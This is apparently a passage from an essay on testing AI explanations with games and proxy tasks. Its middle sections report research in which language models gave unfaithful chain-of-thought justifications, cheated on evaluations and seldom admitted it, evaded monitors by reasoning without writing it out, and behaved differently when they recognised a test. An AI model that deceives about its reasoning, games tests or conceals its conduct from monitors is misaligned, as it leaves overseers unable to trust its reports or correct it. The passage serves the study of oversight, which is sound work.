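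Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because people can't predict an AI's answer without studying the explanation, but they can make a decision without reading it. They cite evidence that people take mental shortcuts even in medical diagnosis, so higher stakes don't guarantee more attention. In another study, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them more attentive, but the group was small and mostly graduate students, so there are other possible reasons.

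If thinking aloud does have this effect, game studies that make people think about explanations may overstate how well those explanations work when people are free to ignore them. The ten people who ranked damaged 9-4-4 players thought aloud, the Four Towers participants wrote down their reasons, and the After-Action Review is designed to make people reflect.

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. Their decision task was still far from deployment, since participants judged photographs of food for a fixed payment and their answers didn't affect what they ate. The experiments compared only two kinds of explanation in one subject area, so they show that a proxy task can mislead, but not how often it does.

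### When language models explain themselves

Language models present all these difficulties at once. They also write explanations of their own behaviour, which readers may mistake for a record of how the model reached its answer. The move scores in 9-4-4 are part of the calculation that selects the move, but a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, may leave out something that determined the answer.

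Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test from April 2025 in which researchers at Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

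Exame also reports an objection to the first result. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence a model's written steps even if the text never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful on other measures. The figures of 25% and 39% may therefore understate how faithful the explanations were. Both models are also now old.

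Asking a model what it did is not a reliable alternative. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models 475 times each and that all five cheated, which AISI defines as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means. When asked, the models identified their own wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI does not think they were trying to deceive anyone, but a person who relied on their answers would still have formed a false mental model.

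Written reasoning can nevertheless help somebody check a model. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that see only a model's actions and final outputs do far worse than those that can see its chain of thought. But in a more recent simulation, described by Exame, one OpenAI model checked records of violations by another and missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A plausible reason may persuade the checker to accept something it would otherwise have questioned, which is also a risk when the checker is a person.

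In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives an example from mathematics. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. The more a model can work out without writing it down, the less of its reasoning a reader can check. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning.

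### Models that recognise a test

MENACE's boxes held the same beads whether or not anyone was studying it, so its behaviour in an experiment was representative of its behaviour elsewhere. A language model, however, may respond to signs that it is being tested. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. They did worse even though they said more often that they were being tested. They wrote this in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

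The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it was a test. Its purpose was to see whether models respect warnings. Infobae reports a success rate of 61.3% in runs where the model guessed this, but 22.8% where it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions. The runs may have differed in other ways, so those figures alone can't establish the cause, but Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling them only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, while naming the right or the wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The test matched the real situations only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

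A person could therefore learn to predict a model accurately in a test and still be wrong about it in use, perhaps without knowing in which direction. The forum writer cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs of test awareness influencing a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

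### The defence of small games

Small games let researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same. When a hospital introduces a system that explains its decisions, it may also retrain its staff and change its procedures, so an improvement could have several causes. In a game, researchers can show two groups the same moves by the same player and vary only the explanation.

A game can also refute the claim that some kind of explanation helps people understand all learned systems, since one simple system where it doesn't help is a counterexample. This is a useful check before anyone spends money on a trial with doctors.

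However, a study that finds no benefit has not necessarily found such a case. Participants may have had too little practice, made little effort or never read the explanation. Koujalgi and colleagues could not rule out low effort or unread explanations in their study. Researchers may also have tested a poor version of a good idea. In Lunar Lander, *State2Explanation* found that giving reasons for actions helped only when the reasons were both filtered and grouped.

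The experiment in which people identified the goals of Ms. Pac-Man players addresses some of these doubts, because the same 100 people used every kind of explanation. They did well with the video but no better than guessing with the saliency map, so lack of effort or a poor grasp of the task can't easily explain their poor results with the map. This is good evidence against the claim that such maps generally help people recognise a player's goal. The maps might still help with a different task, such as an engineer's search for a faulty sensor.

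Positive results have a different weakness, because they may depend on ground truth that only the researchers have and that nobody can look up in deployment. The researchers who altered the Space Invaders screens knew what the flaw was, and Merker and colleagues knew which feature the robot's sentence should name. Baer and colleagues could place their coloured bands accurately because they had written the rule, and people's predictions got much worse when the bands were partly misplaced.

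Researchers can recreate this problem in a small game by making some explanations or recommendations wrong and recording how often participants notice. Buçinca and colleagues did this with their photographs of food. Participants' accuracy differed clearly between the two kinds of explanation only on the plates where the AI's advice was wrong.
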